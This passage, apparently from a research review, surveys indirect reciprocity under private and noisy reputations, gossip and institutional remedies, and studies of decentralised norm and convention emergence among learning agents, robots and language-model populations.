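The robots could have escaped this if B had towed C or D before meeting A, because A would then have rated B as good again. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) proves that under Stern Judging, a single disagreement among *N* players ends in a permanent split with probability 1/*N* if there are no further errors. For 50 players, that is only 2%, but when the group does recover, it takes about 175 interactions on average. If players see 90% of interactions and misperceive 5% of what they see, each interaction produces about two new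 mistakes, so the group never goes that long without an error.

If two observers each misperceive 5% of acts, they will see an act differently 9.5% of the time. Under Stern Judging, they disagree about the donor if they either saw the act differently or already disagreed about the recipient, but not both, because the two differences cancel out. If they agree about the recipient with probability *a*, they therefore agree about the donor with probability 0.905*a* + 0.095(1 − *a*). If they start in full agreement, they agree 90.5% of the time after one judgement, 83% after a chain of two and 56% after a chain of ten. As the chain gets longer, agreement approaches 50%, the level expected by chance.

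Under Image Scoring, the same two observers would agree 90.5% of the time however long the chain, because earlier disagreements don't affect new judgements.

### The leading eight under private information

Hilbe and colleagues tested all of the leading eight with private reputations. In each simulation, 50 players could choose among three strategies: following one of these norms, always helping, or always refusing. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Players tended to imitate those who had higher payoffs, and on rare occasions tried a strategy at random. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction, and each player who saw it had a 5% chance of misperceiving it.

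The table shows the share of time the population followed the norm and the share it consisted of defectors. The rest of the time, it consisted of players who always helped.

| Norm | Norm | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent Standing | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| Judging | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| L1 (no common name) | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| Simple Standing | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Stern Judging | 0.0% | 100.0% |

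The other two norms also prevailed less than 1% of the time. The figure for Judging is misleading, because its followers ended up rating everyone as bad and never helped anybody.

In a separate simulation with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and followers of the Stern Judging norm, the followers rated half of the defectors as good. Their ratings had become random, so they no longer indicated how an agent behaved. A robot could follow the rule "tow those you rate as good" perfectly and still tow defectors as often as helpful robots.

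Simple Standing always recovers from a single disagreement, because any robot can regain its standing by helping somebody. It fails instead because it also gives a good reputation to a defector who refuses to help another defector. In the mixed population, its followers rated 31% of defectors as good, and once defectors had taken over the evolving population, they were almost impossible to dislodge.

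Consistent Standing closes this loophole. It agrees with Stern Judging except when a bad donor meets a bad recipient. In that case, the donor has to help to regain a good reputation. But cooperation rarely exceeded 65% when this norm was common, because players took so long to resolve each disagreement that new ones accumulated.

These players copy whole strategies from one another rather than learning from rewards step by step, so the percentages don't predict how reinforcement learners would behave. The players also never talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest norms that fail in their model could sustain full cooperation if people shared and discussed what they had seen.

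### How much gossip is enough?

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much talking it takes. In their model, players first judge each donor privately and then gossip. In every round of gossip, each player picks another at random and adopts that player's opinion of the person under discussion. The gossip duration *T* is the number of rounds divided by the size of the population. Pires and colleagues use the same formula for its effect:

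disagreement after gossip = disagreement before gossip × e⁻ᵀ

For example, suppose two observers each independently think well of a robot with probability 0.8. The probability that they disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. After gossip of duration *T* = 1, this falls to 0.32 × 0.368, or about 12%. After *T* = 2, it is about 4%.

Half of the resolved disagreements end with both observers thinking well of the robot and half with both thinking badly of it. The chance that they both think well of it rises from 64% to 74%, and the chance that they both think badly of it rises from 4% to 14%. Each observer still thinks well of it with probability 0.8. Gossip therefore makes opinions more alike without making them more accurate. (It also takes time, so like any delayed message it can be out of date.)

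A gossip duration of 1 is long. In a population of 100, it means 100 rounds in which everyone copies somebody, or 10,000 copied opinions about each person. Pires and colleagues describe only one agent copying in each round, but the formula fits the version in which everyone copies.

Cooperation can persist with much less. With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and 2% errors in both acting and judging, Kawakatsu and colleagues' formula gives a critical duration of about 0.12 for Stern Judging. Above this duration, a few defectors can't spread through a population of discriminators. The next table shows solutions to their equations for such a population.

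| Gossip duration *T* | Chance that two players disagree about a third | Average share of players who rate someone as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 70% |
| 1 | 7% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 96% |

Gossip only made opinions more alike in the previous example, but here it also improves reputations because players keep judging one another between periods of gossip. When they agree more, fewer refusals look unjustified, so fewer players lose their standing. But at the critical duration, players help only about 55% of the time. A population of defectors is also stable at every duration, so gossip can protect cooperation but may not start it.

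*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) derives the same critical duration from a more general theory. Both models assume that anyone may talk to anyone. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), players share reputations only within their own gossip group. As the number of groups grows, average reputations fall, and under Stern Judging they can fall far enough for defectors to invade.

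In the gossip-group model, Simple Standing keeps cooperation stable however many groups there are, but in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations it almost never prevailed. Stable here means that a population already following the norm can resist a few defectors. Hilbe and colleagues instead studied where a population ends up over a long period, including after defectors have taken over, and they used a higher error rate.

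### Institutions, tolerance and finer judgements

Players can also agree by consulting a single source. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to gossip between peers. If each player consults the source with probability 80%, the effect is about the same as gossip of duration 1. For 100 players, this takes about 80 consultations about each person instead of 10,000 copied opinions.

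In their model the source is a randomly chosen player, but it could be a public institution that monitors behaviour and broadcasts reputations. The warehouse could keep one register of each robot's standing on a server, or mark offenders visibly, as in the food-taboo experiment. All the robots would then make the same errors, so none would mistake a justified refusal for an offence. They would still need a way to correct the register, because an innocent robot listed as bad gets no help.

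Other remedies change how players judge. An observer can consider whether the donor believed the recipient was bad. In the four-robot example, this would have stopped the trouble at the first step, because the others would have seen that A sincerely rated B as bad. However, the observers would need access to A's private ratings, and a robot that wanted to avoid towing could lie about its ratings.

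*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers players who might sometimes help a recipient they rate as bad, or overlook an act they would normally condemn. This forgiveness can stop a single mistake from spreading, but an observer who can't tell a mistake from a deliberate refusal has to forgive both, which helps defectors.

Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues replace the choice between good and bad with a finer scale in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023). Suppose each robot has a score from 0 to 10 and counts as good at 5 or above. If A misperceives one tow by B, B's score in A's records might fall from 8 to 7, and A would still tow B. A defector's score would keep falling until nobody helped it. However, the robots would respond to defection more slowly, because a robot with a high score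 can refuse several times before it loses its good standing.

### A learner that chooses the norm

In a work-in-progress paper, Pires and colleagues trained a central learner to choose a norm instead of fixing one in advance. The learner observes a population of 100 agents, each of which is a cooperator, a defector or a discriminator. At each step it picks one of 16 possible norms, each covering four cases, and the whole population judges by that norm. One agent may then change its strategy, usually by imitating another that earns more. The learner's reward is the resulting level of cooperation.

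The learner observes only a sample of *L* interactions, each showing whether the donor helped and whether the recipient had a good reputation, but not the agents' strategies. The mix of strategies is therefore a hidden property of the whole population, like the stock of fish or apples in the earlier examples, and there are 5,151 possible mixes.

A small sample of interactions can easily fail to distinguish cooperators from discriminators, because the two treat good recipients the same way and differ only in how they treat bad ones. If 4% of recipients have a bad reputation, a sample of ten interactions includes none of them about two-thirds of the time.

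Pires and colleagues used PPO to train learners with samples of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 interactions, then tested them from every possible starting mix. Larger samples generally led to more cooperation. Learners that saw one interaction at a time used the same norm across broad ranges of mixes and did about as well as random choice of norms. Learners with larger samples matched the norm more closely to the population.

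However, even the learners with large samples achieved less cooperation than keeping one good norm throughout. This was partly because populations often got stuck near universal defection during training, so the learner updated on thousands of nearly identical experiences and lost its ability to handle other mixes of strategies. There were also starting populations that no norm could help. If nearly everyone is a cooperator or a defector, hardly anyone pays attention to reputations, so changing how people earn them has little effect.

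This experiment provides little evidence about decentralised learning, because a single learner sets the norm for everybody and the agents imitate one another instead of learning from their own rewards. Reputations were also fully public during training, so the learner never encountered private disagreement about them.

### Learners that have to earn a reputation

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) make the learner a member of the population. It plays a donation game in which donors choose how much to give, and recipients then publish a rating of the donor. Each agent has its own policies, and its only objective is its own reward, but only one agent learns. The others follow fixed rules, which in some tests are a version of Stern Judging.

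Giving lowers the learner's reward immediately, while the benefit arrives later. The recipient rates the gift, the rating changes the learner's reputation, and the reputation changes how much future donors give. Standard methods have to discover this chain from the rewards alone. Lin and colleagues tried four standard methods, and all four settled on a constant policy in every test where the best policy depended on the partner's reputation. In the main test, the two methods they plotted learned to give almost nothing to anyone. The robot that never enters the aisle fails in a similar way, but here the learner could see the reputations it needed.

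In Lin and colleagues' own method, the learner uses its past dealings with each of the other agents to model how that agent gives and rates. It then uses these models to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its later rewards, multiplying the effects along the chain. In the main test, this learner earned 99% of the reward possible under full cooperation. When each pair met only once in each role, so that the learner could rely only on its reputation, the figure fell to 79%. It still adjusted its gifts to the recipient's reputation, but its ratings of others became constant.

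The result shows that a self-interested agent can learn to follow a norm about distant behaviour if the reputations are public and the other agents don't change. If all of them learned at once, each would have to keep revising its models of the others. Lin and colleagues also describe earlier work by Anastassacos and colleagues (2021), in which several agents learned with public reputation labels. Those agents started cooperating only if some of their partners had fixed strategies or if they received an extra internal reward.

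Language models absorb norms in training. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) measures these norms by how often a model gives a donor a good reputation in each of the four cases. Each model's norm is then a list of four frequencies; an invented example is (0.95, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4). Pires and colleagues put these lists into a population model with different amounts of gossip. They report a wide range of norms across language models, many of them inconsistent and unable to sustain cooperation.

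*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested language-model agents that gossip publicly while playing repeated donation games. No two agents meet more than once, so an agent has a selfish reason to help only if its future partners will hear about it. All the agents receive the same gossip, but they could still disagree about whether to believe it.

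## What does research on decentralised norm emergence show?

Researchers studying norm emergence test whether agents that start without a norm will develop one, whereas reputation models are usually used to test whether an existing norm survives. Since the 1990s, researchers have repeatedly shown that a whole population can agree on a convention even though each agent learns only from its own encounters. Such a convention is global in the sense that everyone shares it, but this doesn't prove that agents with local views can follow norms that are global in the sense of referring to non-local context.

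### Two meanings of "global"

A norm can be global because every agent shares it or because its trigger lies beyond each agent's view, and it can have either property without the other. If every robot in the warehouse keeps left when it meets another in a corridor, that norm is shared by all, but a robot needs no information from outside the corridor to follow it. The dock rule has a trigger beyond each robot's view, but a single robot could follow it while all the others ignored it.

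Nearly all the classic studies test only whether agents come to share a norm. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, separate two strands of research on norms in multi-agent systems. One treats norms as explicit rules backed by sanctions or authorities. The other, which includes their own work, treats norms as patterns of behaviour that arise from repeated local interaction. In their model, a convention is a choice between two states, with no condition attached.

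### How random meetings produce a convention

*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) introduced the standard model. Suppose four robots meet in pairs in narrow corridors, and each keeps either left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and earn 1 point each. Otherwise they block each other and lose 1 point each. Each robot tracks its total points for each side and switches only if the other side's total is higher. Robots A and B start on the left, and C and D start on the right.

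| Who meets | What happens | Totals afterwards (left, right) | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | They pass | A: 1, 0; B: 1, 0 | Nobody |
| B and C | They block each other | B: 0, 0; C: 0, −1 | C, to the left |
| A and D | They block each other | A: 0, 0; D: 0, −1 | D, to the left |

All four now keep left. Every later meeting adds a point for keeping left, so nobody switches back. If C and D had met first instead of A and B, the same process would have put everyone on the right.

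Shoham and Tennenholtz call an update rule "local" if it uses only the agent's own past actions and payoffs, so a robot following one doesn't know, for example, how many others keep left. They also excluded rules that name particular actions or agents, because a designer can't always foresee the choices. In their example, factory robots must all settle on one of two attachment parts invented after the robots were built.

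They proved that, in a class of simple games, a population using this update rule will reach a convention with a probability as close to 1 as desired, given enough meetings, and will then keep it. The number of meetings must grow at least in proportion to *n* log *n* for *n* agents. One reason is that an agent that starts with the wrong action can't correct it before its first meeting. With 100 agents, it takes about 260 random meetings on average for every agent to have at least one.

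In simulations with 100 agents, more than 85% of the agents agreed after 800 meetings in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When agents erased their records each time they switched, they reached that level of agreement in 3,298 trials, so a longer memory was not always better. The theorem also covers the prisoner's dilemma, where the population eventually learns to cooperate, but in practice this took too long to be useful.

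Shoham and Tennenholtz define a convention as a restriction to one action. "Keep left" applies at every meeting, so a robot has no hidden condition to discover. If the robots applied the same update rule to the dock, with equal rewards and penalties but no cue, they would all end up going every time. They would agree with each other but conform to the dock rule in only 70% of episodes.

### When does a norm count as having emerged?

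Simulated agents often explore at random, so researchers rarely require every agent to agree before they count a norm as having emerged. Kittock (1994), in *The Impact of Locality and Authority on Emergent Conventions*, studied how conventions emerge when agents can interact only with some of the others, or when some have authority over others. According to Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, Kittock counts a norm as having emerged when at least 90% of agents choose the same action.

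In *Emergence of Social Norms through Collective Learning in Networked Agent Societies*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) applied the 90% criterion to 100 agents choosing a side of the road. A norm emerged in all 1,000 runs. It took 33 steps when each agent learned from one neighbour at a time, and 7 when each combined what it had learned about all its neighbours. In the slower version, the agents settled on the left 506 times and the right 494 times.

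Such an even split is harmless when either outcome is acceptable. With the dock rule, only one is, because robots that went when the dock was occupied and waited when it was free would always break the rule.

The 90% criterion also measures whether robots act alike instead of whether they follow the rule. If every robot always goes, the population passes. But if 100 robots each had their own dock and followed the rule perfectly, about 30 would be waiting and 70 going at any moment, so the population would fail. A test for a norm with a trigger has to compare agents for which the trigger has the same value. Abeywickrama and colleagues do something similar by measuring agreement separately in each state an agent can be in.

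### Meeting mostly neighbours

Many early models let agents observe a large share of other agents' interactions. Sen and Airiau removed this assumption in a framework they called social learning. Each agent plays a game with a randomly chosen partner, and no other agent sees the result. The agent learns from it before meeting a new partner.

Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, extended this to agents that meet only those nearby. They placed 225 agents on a 15×15 grid whose opposite edges were joined. When two agents met, each earned 4 points if they chose the same side of the road and lost 1 if they didn't. A norm emerged fastest when each agent had only four neighbours, and slowest when anyone could meet anyone. The researchers had thought that small neighbourhoods might produce competing local norms and delay agreement. But with fewer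 neighbours, an agent met each one more often and had fewer different behaviours to adapt to.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a norm as having emerged when the average payoff reached 3.5, which requires 90% of meetings to match. This criterion can't by itself rule out a divided population. Suppose a band of seven rows keeps left and the other eight keep right. Of the grid's 450 neighbouring pairs, 30 lie across a border, so 93% of meetings match and the average payoff is 3.67. In the individual runs they illustrate, however, one side did take over.

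### Why regions can keep different conventions

In a hypothetical row of eight robots, the first four keep left and the last four keep right. Each robot copies the side that most of its neighbours keep, and doesn't change if there is a tie. The two robots at the border each have one neighbour that keeps left and one that keeps right, so neither changes. The others already match their neighbours, so they don't change either. The row stays divided permanently, even though six of its seven neighbouring pairs match.

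Researchers call such groups self-reinforcing substructures. *From Local to Global Norm Emergence* (2021) proposes dissolving them by creating new ties between agents. In the row, connecting the fifth robot to the first gives the fifth two neighbours that keep left and one that keeps right, so it switches and the border moves one place. Similar ties for the sixth and seventh robots would convert them too, and the eighth would then switch without a new tie. Because each tie takes resources, the paper uses a measure based on information entropy to choose ties so that as few as possible are needed. The method was effective in the paper's experiments on artificial and real-world networks.

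Movement can also shift the border between conventions. In Shymanski and colleagues' model, ordinary agents all start with the old convention and copy the local majority, while a committed minority never changes its convention and moves by swapping places with neighbours. In many versions of the model, the minority's convention always took over eventually, and how quickly depended mainly on mobility. Earlier research had typically found that about 20–30% of a population must be committed to overturn a convention.

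When agents use a code to tell each other about triggers they cannot observe, regional differences in that code matter. If two beeps mean "dock occupied" in one half of a warehouse and "dock free" in the other, an accurate message will mislead any robot that crosses between them. In *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020) found that connections across the whole network led agents trained by reinforcement learning to develop a shared code and prevented local dialects from forming.

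### Supervisors that pool reports

Adding supervisors can also speed up agreement. In *Accelerating Norm Emergence*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2016) divided agents into clusters, each with its own supervisor. After every round, each agent reports its role in the game, its action and its reward. The supervisor estimates how good each action is, compares its estimates with those of a neighbouring supervisor, and sends back rules that forbid actions and suggestions that make them more or less attractive.

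With supervisors, the network of who could meet whom hardly affected how quickly agents converged. In a game where agents had to coordinate on one of six actions, they took between 141 and 149 rounds to converge on all five types of network tested. Varying the number of neighbours from 2 to 99 in a population of 100 also made almost no difference. Supervising agents in clusters of about 15 worked as well as having a single supervisor for everyone, and the population still converged, though more slowly, when some supervisors were switched off.

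The only "state" in these experiments is an agent's role in the encounter, which the agent knows. But robots could use the same structure to share information about a dock. A robot that lost points for entering would report the loss, and its supervisor could warn others in the next round. The experiments include no changing condition like this, so they don't show whether supervisors would learn to pass on such warnings while they were still true. Pooling also makes the learning partly centralised.

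*Using Communication to Reduce Locality in Multi-Robot Learning* (Mataric, 1997) addresses missing information more directly. In one experiment, four robots learned social rules while broadcasting to others nearby. They shared sensor data because a robot could not sense everything relevant to its task, and shared rewards because one robot's action could benefit another. A robot at the aisle needs shared sensor data for the same reason.

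### Conventions that depend on context

Some studies of emergence include norms that require different actions in different situations. *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies* (2015) describes agents that have to schedule meetings with their neighbours. Each agent plays one or two of four roles, such as team member or coordinator. Agents prefer different time periods depending on their role, and some pairs of roles can't share a period. A norm exists when all pairs of agents in the same two roles, anywhere in the society, make the same choice.

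In this paper, an agent's "social context" is the set of roles that it and its neighbours play, so the agent can observe it locally. Agents also exchange their decisions with neighbours. In simulations with 10 to 200 agents, 90% of agents usually reached agreement within 1,000 rounds, except in some networks where agents had few neighbours.

Different roles may use different names for the same period, and nobody knows in advance which names correspond. But the correspondences are fixed, so an agent can learn them once by trial and error and rely on them afterwards, whereas the state of the dock changes between episodes.

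Abeywickrama and colleagues use a context that changes. In their simulation, one car waits to turn at a T-junction while another approaches on the main road. Each chooses to go or yield depending on its role and on whether the gap between them is comfortable, tight or dangerously small. The norm "yield when the gap is small" applies only in some conditions, but both cars observe the gap before they choose.

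### Joining an existing convention

A new robot may have to fit in with a population that has already settled on a convention. An early method for this comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. The newcomer trains in simulation alongside other learning agents, but also receives a few samples of what the real population does. Training maximises

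expected reward + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

where the sum covers the observed pairs of situation *s* and action *a*, and λ sets how much weight they get. The reward teaches the newcomer how to do the task, and the observations steer it towards the right convention.

In one test, ten agents drove around a grid, seeing their own goals and any nearby agents. Some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent moved to a population that drove on the other side did badly. Agents trained together have the same problem when researchers replace their partners. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for a newcomer trained with rewards to learn which side a population used. So few were needed because training with rewards had already narrowed the possibilities to two, and choosing between two equally likely conventions takes one bit of information. Imitating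 the same observations without the reward was not enough to learn to drive.

Another test did hide the trigger from one agent. A listener had to move to one of three landmarks, but only a speaker knew which one. The speaker could send one of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes with a different symbol for each landmark. Pairs trained together did well, but when Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a speaker with a listener from a different training run, the two did poorly because they used different codes. A relatively small number of observations fixed this.

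The listener could act on a fact it couldn't see because a better-informed partner sent it a message. But its training used a critic with information from both agents, so this was not decentralised learning. The researchers also assumed that the existing population had a stable convention. At the dock, a newcomer that knows the rule for a light is either "wait at red" or "wait at green" could learn which from one reliable sighting of a robot waiting.

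### Populations of language models

Language models can form conventions without further training by adapting to a record of earlier rounds in their prompts. Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that populations of language-model agents developed shared conventions through repeated play when any two agents could be paired. They also found collective bias, meaning that a population can favour one convention even if its members show no preference when tested alone. A committed minority could overturn an established convention.

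Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested agents that could meet only their neighbours. They ran 432 simulations of 16 agents, each with three neighbours. All the agents were instances of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. In each of 1,600 rounds, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt contained the results of its last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

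Four of the eight networks had short paths between agents. The other four had longer paths, and many of these also had tighter local clusters. The table compares the two groups. A run has "settled" when the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, even if several letters remain.

| Meetings remembered | Matches at the end, short paths | Matches at the end, clustered | Rounds to settle, short paths | Rounds to settle, clustered |
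|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% | – | – |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

When agents had the longest memory, clustered networks settled about three times as fast as the other networks but ended up more divided. Neighbours matched in 89% of meetings, while different parts of the network kept different letters. In both kinds of network, more letters survived when agents remembered more. Agents that linked separate groups matched their partners less often than other agents in the same network, especially when they had longer memories, because they remembered conflicting choices.

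A model in which each agent predicts its partner's next choice from recent choices fitted the agents' behaviour better than one in which each agent repeats whatever earned it the most points. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the recorded situations to two other language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of them, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. The results are therefore probably not peculiar to one language model, although the researchers did not rerun whole populations with the other two.

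Agents in this game predict a partner's choice from its past choices, and a robot might infer the state of a dock from another robot's behaviour in the same way. But the agents only have to predict their partner's choice, because the prompt states the rules and payoffs and no distant condition affects which letter is right.

### Which findings apply to hidden triggers?

Agreement on a code does carry over, because the meaning of a signal is a convention, like the meaning of a traffic light's colours. Suppose a robot beside the dock always sees the dock's state correctly and sends one of two signals to a robot at the aisle. The receiver can tell from its reward whether it read the signal correctly. Simulated cars have already learned which value of a traffic light means "stop" from rewards that aren't defined in terms of the light, although the cars shared one network.

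The 90% criterion is less reassuring for a code than for a convention about which side of the corridor to use. If 90% of robots use one code and 10% use its reverse, two randomly chosen robots understand each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Obeying the signal is still better than always going, which conforms 70% of the time. But if fewer than about 82% of robots share the majority code, robots misread signals so often that always going is better. The findings about regional conventions also apply to codes, because a robot that moves between regions may misread accurate signals.

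The guarantee of convergence applies only to games in which an agent's payoff depends on nothing but its own action and its partner's, so the agent can learn all it needs from repeated meetings. When the payoff also depends on the dock, the robot can learn the average result of each action from more meetings, but not the dock's current state.

A population also cannot keep up with the dock by forming a new convention each time the dock changes state. The busier dock switches with probability 0.02 per step, so it stays in one state for 50 steps on average. Even with supervisors, the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments needed about 140 rounds to agree. If each round took one step, the dock would typically have changed two or three times before the robots agreed on how to respond to its original state.
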